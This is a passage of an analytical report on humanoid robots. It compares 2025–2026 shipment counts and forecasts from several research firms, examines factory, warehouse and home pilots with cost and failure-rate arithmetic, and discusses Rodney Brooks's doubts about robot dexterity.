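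Wheeled robots may explain part of this conflict. IDC says the largest class of robots accounts for 41.6% of revenue. Since that is less than half, IDC must divide the market into at least three classes, one of which could be humanoids on wheels. The IFR also counts wheeled humanoids if they are tall enough.

### Shipments in 2026

Every firm counted more humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that makers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in those six months, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000. TechNode (2026) gives the lowest figure, about 19,100, which matches data from another research firm, Smart Analytics Global (SAG).

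| First half of 2026 | SAG | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 8,400 | about 9,700 | over 8,600 |
| Unitree | about 5,900 | over 7,000 | about 5,000 |
| All other makers (by subtraction) | about 4,800 | about 5,300 | about 11,400 |
| Total | about 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |

The three firms' totals agree more closely than their breakdowns by manufacturer. IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree, and it counts twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do. China has more than 140 humanoid manufacturers, so the total can change by thousands depending on which manufacturers a firm includes and which of their products it counts as humanoids.

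Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a far higher figure from a Chinese industry committee: over 40,000 robots shipped from China alone in those six months. AgiBot, the market leader, says it shipped 9,700. If both figures are right, the other Chinese makers shipped more than 30,000, nearly twice as many as all of AgiBot's competitors worldwide could have shipped even by IDC's count. The committee may be counting small or toy-like machines, and its figure deserves little weight.

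Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), which brings the total for the first nine months to over 38,000. AgiBot's share of the third-quarter shipments was 28.8%, or about 4,600 robots. Adding Counterpoint's first-half figure for AgiBot and the company's 2025 deliveries gives about 19,500. This is close to the 20,000 robots that AgiBot announced it had produced in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), though Counterpoint may get some of its data from the company.

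AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots in the third quarter than its quarterly average for the first half. UBTECH's shipments grew the most, from about 1,000 robots in the whole first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter. That growth accounts for just over half of the rise in quarterly shipments worldwide. IT Home links it to a new series of lifelike robots that greet visitors, give tours and appear at exhibitions.

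### What buyers do with the robots

Counterpoint reports what percentage of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to each use. The numbers below are those percentages applied to a total of 22,000 robots.

| Use | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, data production and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
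| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. With service and guidance included, about 8,000 robots went to some kind of practical use.

IDC reaches a similar result with its own categories. Koetsier reports that 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, which leaves about 7,700 robots for everything else. A year earlier, everything else made up only 16.2% of a much smaller market, or about 760 robots. Shipments for practical uses grew about tenfold in a year, roughly twice as fast as the whole market.

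Prices also suggest a shift towards more capable machines. IDC's revenue and shipment figures imply an average price of about $24,000 a robot in 2025 and just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026. The average was $37,000 in the first half of 2025, so it must have dropped sharply later that year, probably because of cheap small models, and then partly recovered. Koetsier describes the price as falling because he compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025.

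SAG describes a market already made up mostly of working robots, with "industrial and commercial" applications taking more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). This conflicts with Counterpoint and IDC unless "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for performances or buy to record data. A dancing robot at a shopping centre is a commercial product, but its sale is poor evidence that humanoids can replace workers. Counterpoint and IDC have separate data and agree on a much lower share, so theirs is the safer estimate.

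Buyers who use robots to produce training data expect robots to become useful later, so their purchases are no evidence that robots are dexterous now. This demand could collapse if training on the data disappoints, or if first-person video of people at work turns out to be a cheap substitute. The data could also bring useful robots closer, since a shortage of physical data is one of the bottlenecks Wang identifies.

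Service and guidance is the fastest-growing use. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to it, and IT Home reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. One customer would then have nearly as many humanoids as all the world's warehouses received in the first half of the year. Robots that greet and entertain visitors may well be worth what they cost, so they can count as productive deployment. But they need little dexterity, so growth in their numbers is weak evidence of when robots could staff a supply chain. They also work among crowds, so they are relevant to the risk of a single robot injuring someone.

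### How much work the factory robots represent

The 4,000 humanoids for factories and warehouses are few compared with the ordinary robots that factories install. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and more than 600,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At the 2025 rate, they install about 300,000 in six months, or 75 for each of those humanoids. The federation expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026. That increase of about 54,000 is close to the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship for all purposes that year.

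Few of the 4,000 robots have permanent jobs. IT Home reports that Ethan Qi, Counterpoint's associate director, says their use in manufacturing and logistics is still at the proof-of-concept stage and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. The Straits Times quotes Bieller as saying that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". If each pilot used 20 robots, an illustrative figure, 4,000 robots would be enough for 200 pilots.

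The same number of robots can do very different amounts of work. The illustrative cases below use the measures of speed and human help introduced with the market models.

| How 4,000 factory robots are used | Human workers' output, less help given |
|---|---|
| Two hours of an eight-hour shift, half human speed, six minutes of help an hour | 400 |
| One full shift, same speed and help | 1,600 |
| Two full shifts, human speed, no help | 8,000 |

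The largest result is twenty times the smallest, but all three cases would look identical in shipment data. Telling them apart requires the hours worked, the robots' speed and the intervention rate. A buyer's second order is also informative, because a company that has run ten robots for a year knows these figures even if it does not publish them. But published counts do not separate repeat orders from first ones.

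Shipment counts do show that factories can build tens of thousands of humanoids a year and that enough buyers exist at current prices. They also give a rough idea of how many robots could share a fault. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total in the first half of 2026, so a bad update from either company could reach thousands of robots, whatever they were used for. The two companies' combined share fell to 55% in the third quarter as UBTECH expanded.

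### Short-range forecasts against the counts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated sales. In 2024, Omdia expected the market to reach 10,000 robots a year by 2027, but it counted more than that in 2025. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China, which counts only sales to customers, from 14,000 to 28,000 and then to 50,000, according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). In April, the research firm TrendForce predicted that China's output would rise by 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026). Applied to IDC's figures for 2025, that growth would mean about 33,000 robots.

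Counterpoint's total for the first nine months allows a test of these forecasts before the year ends. The table assumes that Chinese makers produced 95% of the 38,000 robots, or about 36,000.

| Forecast for 2026 | Number | Needed in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China, first version | 14,000 | Passed by June |
| Morgan Stanley, China, second version | 28,000 | Passed by September |
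| UBS, world | 30,000 | Passed by September |
| TrendForce, China | about 33,000 | Passed by September |
| Morgan Stanley, China, third version | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| Counterpoint, world | over 50,000 | 12,000 |
| SAG, world | about 60,000 | 22,000 |
| Bank of America, world | 90,000 | 52,000 |

Makers shipped over 16,000 robots in the third quarter, so Counterpoint's forecast and Morgan Stanley's latest one can be met without further growth in quarterly shipments. Meeting SAG's forecast would take a rise of more than a third in the fourth quarter. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 would require fourth-quarter shipments to be more than three times the third quarter's, which is very unlikely. The high path to 2035 starts from that 90,000. Starting nearer 55,000 would delay the path by about nine months at the growth rate the bank expects, so even a large miss in 2026 would change the long-range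 date only slightly.

Forecasts of how the robots would be used have been too optimistic. Counterpoint expected industry and logistics to take 72% of installations in 2027, but manufacturing, warehousing and logistics took only 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year. In August 2026, Counterpoint was more cautious, expecting service and industrial uses to overtake shows, data production and research "over the next five years". Its earlier forecast that cumulative installations would exceed 100,000 by 2027 looks easy to meet, as 2025 and 2026 together should bring over 66,000.

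So a funder relying on the forecasts would have expected too few robots in total and too many in factories. Forecasters may repeat this mistake when they raise long-range figures because sales are strong. IDC has raised its 2030 forecast from just over 510,000 to over 750,000, Koetsier reports, while 69% of the robots go to research, teaching, exhibitions and public data centres.

### How far Chinese state support and investors inflate demand

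Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 according to IDC, and over 97% according to SAG. Most humanoids also went to customers in China, about 75% in 2025 by Interact's estimate and about 78% in the first half of 2026 by IDC's. Decisions by the Chinese government can therefore change the world total substantially.

State support raises shipment counts in two ways. It helps manufacturers build more robots and charge less for them, and Wang considers the government's material support the main reason they expanded rapidly in 2025. Public bodies also buy robots or help others buy them, and the government data centres in IDC's breakdown are among these customers.

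Purchases by related companies can also make demand look stronger than it is. For example, a car-parts maker might invest 50 million yuan in a robot start-up and then order 100 robots at 200,000 yuan each (illustrative figures). The start-up could then announce 20 million yuan in sales, paid for by its own shareholder. The shareholder could profit even if the robots stand idle, because the order makes the start-up look successful and raises the value of the shareholder's stake. Wang expects buyers in the near term to be mostly well-funded companies, including those with capital or supply-chain ties to the robot makers. He does not quantify these purchases.

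Sales outside China give a rough lower limit for demand that does not depend on the Chinese state. If 22% of the 25,000 robots IDC counted went to customers outside China, those customers bought about 5,500 in six months, more than the roughly 4,700 bought worldwide in the first half of 2025. The limit is only rough because some foreign buyers might not have bought if Chinese support had not lowered the price. Still, it is hard to explain the growth by subsidies alone.

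Unitree's accounts are consistent with this. The company sells mainly to researchers, teachers and developers, and in the first nine months of 2026 it made a profit, excluding one-off items, of 349 million yuan on revenue of 1,817 million, according to Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026). Its customers evidently pay more than the robots cost to make. But Unitree's sales expenses tripled from a year earlier, rising from 6.5% to 12.7% of revenue, and its profit excluding one-off items fell by 19%.

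Factory demand is much more doubtful. Wang found no large, long-term deployment in 2025 made for purely commercial reasons. Foreign sales are not evidence of factory demand either, because Wang attributes them mainly to universities and entertainment. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that the industry has since moved from demonstration orders and policy-backed pilots to "genuine commercial scenarios". The growth in theme parks and shops supports his claim, but Counterpoint still classes the factory and warehouse projects as trials. Of the 4,000 robots that factories and warehouses received in the first half of 2026, the number bought purely because their work was worth the price could be close to zero.

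## How robots perform in factories, warehouses and homes

Few companies that run pilots publish all the figures needed to judge whether a robot is worth its price: its working hours, speed, failure rate and intervention rate. Most published pilot results describe robots that either do one narrow task reliably or attempt several tasks and often fail or depend on a human operator.

### Factories and warehouses

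At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture during an 11-month pilot, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Figure aimed for 84-second cycles, with all three parts placed correctly in over 99% of cycles and no human interventions in a shift. It does not state whether the robots met these targets.

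At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts required 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged about 150 seconds of running time per cycle. This is nearly twice the target, but the average may include time spent waiting for the line and slower early months. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, BMW spokesman Torka confirms that the robot helped build more than 30,000 cars, but gives no success or intervention rate.

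AgiBot's G2 robots move tablet computers between a conveyor and testing machines at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang, China. The company broadcast six days of this work live in June 2026. AGIBOT (2026) reports 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks, a line output of 17,625 tablets and a success rate of 99.99%. Eight robots took part, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026).

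*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) describes one failure that required a person to step in. A robot lost contact with the test equipment, and two tablets were stacked together. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. Two mishandled tablets out of 17,625 would match the reported 99.99% success rate.

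Engineers had fixed about 60 problems since the robots arrived at the factory in December 2025, including misread sensors that caused collisions. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that robots must match human workers' pace while staying very reliable. He called this "the key problem we still need to solve".

Agility's Digit has worked since June 2024 at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, for the logistics company GXO. It lifts plastic containers, called totes, from mobile robots onto conveyors. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) does not disclose how many robots did the work, how fast they were or how often people helped. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that Agility puts Digit's accuracy at about 98%, which would mean about 2,000 errors per 100,000 totes.

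Moving 100,000 totes in 17 months averages about 270 per working day. A person moving one tote a minute, a pace chosen for illustration, would need four and a half hours to move that many. The robots may not have worked every day, so the average roughly measures their total output, not their speed.

GXO has nevertheless ordered more Digit robots. *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that GXO will put them in two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee. This repeat order is better evidence of commercial value than any published success rate, because GXO knows how its robots really perform.

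Agility's accounts show that customers have paid little for robot work so far. In *Agility Robotics*, the venture investor Sankar (2026) found that $1.1 million of the company's $1.8 million in 2025 sales went to related parties, mainly one of its own investors. The item that includes rental income came to $213,349, enough to rent about two robots for a year at Agility's new price of $8,500 a month.

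The Chinese battery maker CATL uses a humanoid called Moz, made by Spirit AI, to plug in connectors and test finished battery packs. CATL claims a success rate of over 99%, cycle times similar to human specialists' and three times the daily workload, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*. If the cycle times are similar, the extra output must come from longer hours. Caixin Global's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) describes the project as a test and reports that a firm belonging to CATL's co-founder has invested in Spirit AI.

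Counterpoint Research reports that CATL has also tested the S1, a wheeled robot from Galbot, and that Galbot announced a successful trial in March 2026. AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line* lists a payload of 50 kg and an operating time of eight hours, which are the robot's specifications rather than results from its work.

In May 2026, Figure's robot, the Figure 03, competed against a human intern at the company's headquarters. Each spent ten hours placing packages on a conveyor with the barcode facing down. The intern sorted 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, according to ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026), so the robot worked at 98.5% of the intern's speed. Experts quoted by Business Insider called the task narrow and noted pauses and occasional errors, according to a summary on goargulaainews.web.app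 (2026).

### Homes and remote operators

Robots do much worse in homes, where the rooms and objects keep changing. In September 2026, Figure published tests in which its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. With a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, they completed it in 9%.

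1X sells its household robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In an early press test, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all these movements.

1X openly sells this help as part of the product. NEO is supposed to do basic chores on its own, but for an unfamiliar one, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States. The employee sees through the cameras in the robot's head and controls its movements, while its lights change colour to show that a person is in control. 1X uses the sessions as training data. According to Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, chief executive Bernt Børnich believes remote control will never disappear, partly because it could let someone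 repair equipment at a remote site.

At an illustrative $26 an hour for an operator's time, the monthly fee of $499 would pay for about 19 hours, or less than 40 minutes a day. 1X would therefore lose money on subscribers who relied on operators for longer, unless the training data was worth enough to 1X to cover the loss. The fee would pay for more hours if the operators were cheaper workers abroad. Wang expects remote control to succeed commercially first in dangerous work and where wages differ greatly between regions.

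Companies do not always disclose when people are controlling their robots remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, remote operators controlled some of what the Optimus robots did as they poured drinks and chatted with guests. Elon Musk did not mention this on stage, SMARTmania reports. Viewers cannot tell from a video whether a person is controlling a robot, so they have to take the company's word that it is autonomous unless outsiders can inspect the control system.

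Remote control could let the robot fleet grow large before AI can do the work unaided. These robots could still injure people or be hacked, but AI systems would continue to depend on human labour because people would be doing much of the work.

| Robot and place | Robots and hours | Speed against a person | Success rate | Human help | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | 2 robots, 1,250 hours | Not stated | Target over 99%, result not stated | Target zero a shift, result not stated | Figure; BMW confirms the number of cars |
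| AgiBot G2, Longcheer | 8 robots, 64 hours | Customer says pace is still a problem | 99.99% | One case reported | AgiBot, with a live broadcast |
| Digit, GXO | Not stated for this site | Not stated | About 98% | Not stated | Agility |
| Moz, CATL | – | About equal | Over 99% | – | CATL, which has ties to the maker |
| Figure 03, Figure's headquarters | 10-hour contest | 98.5% | – | None, by Figure's account | Figure, with a live broadcast |
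| Figure, 30 homes | – | – | 56% of whole chores | – | Figure |
| NEO, press test | 1 robot | – | – | Throughout | Journalists who watched |

### How small failure rates add up

If a chore has n steps and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, its chance of finishing without help is pⁿ. This assumes that failures are independent and that the robot cannot correct its own mistakes. The table applies the formula to a 50-step chore. It also shows how often a factory robot would fail in eight hours at one cycle a minute, or 480 cycles.

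| Success per step or cycle | 50-step chore finished unaided | Failures in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | About 5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | One every two shifts |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | One every 21 shifts |

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time can still need its owner's help with two chores in five. At the same success rate, a faster robot also makes more errors per hour. At the pace of the package contest, a 99% success rate would mean about 127 errors in ten hours.

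The formula implies that Figure would have to cut failures per step by a factor of about 11 to raise the share of completed household chores from 56% to 95%, however many steps the chores involve. By the same calculation, its human-behaviour data reduced failures per step by a factor of about four.

Robots that can recover from mistakes don't need to be as accurate on the first try. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and corrects nine in ten of its failures has an effective success rate of 99.9%. AgiBot's robot at Longcheer partly recovered by switching to another station, but a person still had to deal with the stacked tablets.

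### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost formula used earlier for market models took the robot's working hours as given. Those hours depend on its service life and uptime, and the cost of help depends on the intervention rate. With these included, the cost of one hour of human work is

(P ÷ (L × S × u) + m₁ + i × h × w) ÷ v

where P, m₁, w and v are the purchase price, hourly running cost, helper's wage and relative speed, as before. L is the service life in years, S is the number of scheduled hours a year, and u, the uptime, is the share of those hours in which the robot works. The robot needs i interventions per working hour, and each takes h hours of staff time.

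Let F stand for the first two terms, the cost of the robot itself per working hour. The robot matches a worker's wage W when

i = (v × W − F) ÷ (h × w)

Digit 5, the next version of Agility's robot, will cost about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That comes to about $400,000 over the five-year life Agility assumes. Sankar estimates that a warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including taxes and benefits.

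The table uses $26 for both the worker and the helper. It also uses illustrative values of 2,080 scheduled hours a year for each daily shift, 90% uptime and five minutes of staff time for each intervention.

| Case | Robot's cost per working hour | Intervention rate at which it matches the wage |
|---|---|---|
| One shift a day, human speed | $43 | None: too expensive even without help |
| Two shifts, human speed | $21 | 2.1 an hour |
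| Two shifts, 90% of human speed | $21 | 0.9 an hour |
| Two shifts, 80% of human speed | $21 | None: too expensive even without help |
| Three shifts, 80% of human speed | $14 | 3 an hour |
| Two shifts, human speed, each failure idles 30 people for five minutes | $21 | One every 14 hours |

At one cycle a minute, 2.1 interventions an hour mean a success rate of about 96%, and higher rates are claimed for several of the pilots. A robot that works alone may therefore already be reliable enough if it is fast and has two full shifts of work. On a production line, where one fault can stop dozens of people from working, it would need a success rate of about 99.9%.

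Sankar calculates that a rented Digit 5 would match a worker's cost at about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts, but he leaves out the cost of human help. If that help costs $26 an hour, one five-minute intervention during each hour the robot works raises the break-even point from about 327 hours a month to 357.

**Battery life.** The current Digit works for about two hours for each hour of charging, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, so it can work at most 16 hours a day. That is barely more than the 15 hours per working day needed to reach 330 hours a month. Agility wants Digit 5 to run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, which would allow more than 20 hours of work a day, but does not expect general sales until the end of 2027. Figure 03 needs recharging after three to four hours, AI Directory reports, so several robots probably took turns against the single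 intern. A customer who needs one station staffed continuously may have to pay for more than one robot.

The robots' service life is uncertain because no current model has been in use for five years. In 2025, Agility wrote down the value of its equipment, mostly robots at customer sites, by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects that early robots did not last five years. If Digit 5 lasted only two and a half years, it would cost $33 an hour on two shifts, which is more than the worker costs, even before counting any human help the robot needs.

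Hands and arms wear quickly. In Figure's robots at BMW, the hardware that failed most often was the forearm, where Figure had packed motors and electronics into a small space that was hard to cool. A Beijing research institute bought ten humanoids, and five broke within two months, according to All About Industries. The arms overheated so often that the institute bought fans for them.

1X claims that some of NEO's wrist joints have survived more than two million movements under heavy load, according to Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان*. A joint that moved once per package at the pace of the package contest would reach two million movements after about 1,570 hours, or 65 days of non-stop work. The same wrist could last for years in a home, where it would move far less often.

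### Autonomy, profit and variety

Wang describes autonomy, return on investment and the ability to handle varied tasks as an "impossible triangle" for humanoids, in which improving one comes at the expense of another. Engineers can make a robot autonomous and reliable by training it for one station, but then the return from that single task has to cover the engineering cost. A robot that handles more tasks fails more often, and having people correct those failures costs money.

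Longcheer's experience supports this explanation. Li says engineers must train the robots further for every new application. AGIBOT claims it completed the installation within 36 hours, but the engineers spent months fixing faults. If adapting a robot to a new task costs $300,000 (an illustrative figure), the cost per robot is $3,000 for a customer with 100 identical stations and $150,000 for one with two.

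None of the pilots shows all three qualities. AgiBot's robots came closest to autonomy and took part in more than four workflows, but all of these were part of tablet inspection. GXO is a repeat paying customer for Digit, which suggests that it expects a return, but Digit's work there is moving totes. Figure's household robots attempted different chores on their own and failed at 44% of them. NEO can attempt many chores, but a person may have to control it.

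A year or two of pilots is too little evidence to call this "impossible", and Figure's gain from new training data shows that robots can become more versatile quickly. Commercial use can also grow while each robot does only one task, because a company with hundreds of identical stations doesn't need its robots to do anything else. Maintaining a whole supply chain without people would involve many different tasks, though specialised machines could do some of them.

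### What pilots cannot show

Robot vendors usually help choose the task and site for a pilot, and they decide which results to publish. Failed pilots may never become public, so published results probably overstate what a typical customer would achieve.

Even the published figures are unreliable. AgiBot's April 2026 announcement gives the success rate at Longcheer as "over 99%" on the company's site but "over 99.9%" in the version carried by AAP, which allows only a tenth as many failures. The Shanghai government says the June trial ran "24/7" with a 100% success rate at sorting tablets. But Zhang reports shifts from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which fit AgiBot's total of 64 hours. Running around the clock for six days would have taken 144 hours.

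What counts as a "task" can also vary. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at 18 to 20 seconds per operation. One robot could perform at most 1,600 such operations in that time, so either more than one robot was working or some operations counted as several tasks.

Short trials also give little information about rare failures. If a robot completes n tasks without error, and failures are independent, its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. For 2,283 tasks, that limit is about one failure in 760. Demonstrating a success rate of 99.99% would take about 30,000 tasks without error. June's two failures in 17,625 tasks are still compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 2,800. A later change to the lighting, the product or the software could make the earlier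 record irrelevant.

The pilots provide the least evidence about safety near people. BMW added barriers and partitions around its robots, and Agility's robots have worked in protected cells away from employees, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit has logged more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, but those hours are weak evidence of what would happen if it shared an aisle with people.

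## The dispute over whether robots can learn dexterity

Developers hope that larger models and more training data will take robots beyond the narrow tasks of today's pilots, but two prominent roboticists doubt this will happen soon. Brooks argues that developers collect the wrong kind of data, because it leaves out touch and force. Goldberg (2025) argues in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that they have far too little data of the right kind. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because more ordinary video would still contain no touch data, and robots with good touch sensors would still need examples to learn from.

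### Brooks's argument from touch

Makers of humanoids promise robots that can take over existing manual jobs without changing how people organise the work. Brooks points out that the robots can do this only if they handle objects about as well as people do. He considers this uncontroversial, because it is the makers' own reason for copying the human body.

Robot hands have improved slowly. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm pick up and stack blocks. The gripper with two parallel fingers, developed a few years later, is still the most common robot hand. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that nobody has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. He adds that suction grippers have become much better since 2018, while learning methods have failed to speed up progress with jointed hands.

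People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands. Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 mechanoreceptors that respond to light pressure in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and tension. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman who took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. But she still lit the match, and she had little chance to practise while numb. The film is good evidence that touch makes delicate work faster, but much weaker evidence that the work requires it.

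Ordinary video records where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. In Brooks (2025), *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, he says newcomers think that robotics means specifying motions, when the real task is to decide which forces to apply and when. A simple case illustrates the difference. To lift an object between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

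m × g ÷ (2 × μ)

where m is the object's mass, g is 9.8 newtons per kilogram and μ measures the friction between finger and object. A 400-gram cup needs about 5 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.4 and about 10 newtons if it is wet and μ is 0.2 (illustrative values). The two lifts look the same on camera. A person feels the first slight slip and squeezes harder, but a model that has learned only from the video has to guess.

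Brooks mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla. In September 2025, Figure announced that it would teach its robots new skills directly from everyday video of people. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts and picked things up. Teleoperation, which many other developers use, has a similar weakness because the operator feels little or nothing through the controls.

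Supporters of learning from raw data have a ready answer to Brooks. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved enormously once engineers stopped programming theories of sound, sight and grammar and let networks learn from examples. Brooks replies that in all three fields engineers first put the data into a form suited to the task:

- Speech software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
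- Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture. Kunihiko Fukushima took this design from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.
- Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, about 50,000 of them for English. They then represent each token as a list of numbers, so that tokens with similar uses have similar lists.

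Engineers have no established way to record, store and play back touch, so they don't know which parts of the signal a robot needs.

Brooks's argument is weakest on language. He admits that language models became fluent without the experience of the physical world that researchers had long expected them to need. Tokens are also a poor example of human engineering, because software finds them largely by itself from statistics of the text. If a network can learn to write about cups without seeing one, another might learn roughly how hard to grip a cup by seeing which ones slip.

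One reader of the essay pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. His answer is convincing for work done out of sight, but in many manual tasks the hands stay in view, and a robot can carry cameras on its wrists.

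Brooks also thinks that developers train robots to learn the wrong thing. With most current methods, a robot learns a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to its next action. People seem instead to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Brooks is confident that his objections to both the data and the policy will hold for at least ten years. He also suspects, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

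His dated predictions differ in how easily events could refute them.

| Made in | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Dexterous robot hands become generally available between 2030 and 2040 | General availability before 2030, or none by 2040 |
| March 2025 | Deployed dexterity stays "pathetic" next to human hands beyond 2036 | No agreed measure |
| September 2025 | The first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away | One such deployment before September 2035 |

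Brooks has since said that the dexterity of deployed robots may improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic, which makes the second prediction almost impossible to test. The third prediction is the strictest, and GXO's repeat order for Digit could already count against it, depending on whether the robots are profitable and whether lifting containers requires "minimal dexterity".

Brooks has a direct commercial interest in the dispute, because investors have asked him why his company, Robust.AI, bothers with wheeled robots if humanoids are about to take over. He also has unusual experience with humanoids. His previous company delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories between 2012 and 2018. Those robots did paid work with simple grippers or suction cups, so his own record suggests that a humanoid can be useful without dexterous hands.

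### Holson's everyday tasks

Holson, one of Brooks's colleagues at Robust.AI, provided a good test of these doubts in 2025. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he set 15 household tasks that he thought would push robots beyond what learning from demonstrations could then achieve. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, within ten times Holson's own time. The first robot to succeed won, even if it succeeded only once.

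Robots completed nearly all the tasks within three months. In his follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson writes that this was a year and three months sooner than he expected, and lists what remained unclaimed.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
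| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier form |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done | Use a dog-waste bag: done | Peel an orange without tools: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

IHMC Robotics won the first medal by getting a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. Most of the other medals went to Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 model. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes ten of the tasks in the table. It also describes a robot peeling an orange with a metal tool, which the company doesn't count because the rules forbade tools. Scientific American gives the company's total as 11, so it probably included the orange.

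Physical Intelligence took a model it had already trained on many other robot tasks and trained it further on each of Holson's. Most of his tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and turning a sock inside out needed about eight. On average, the robots completed the task in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through. To test how much the earlier robot training mattered, the company also started from a standard vision-language model that had never controlled a robot. That version completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

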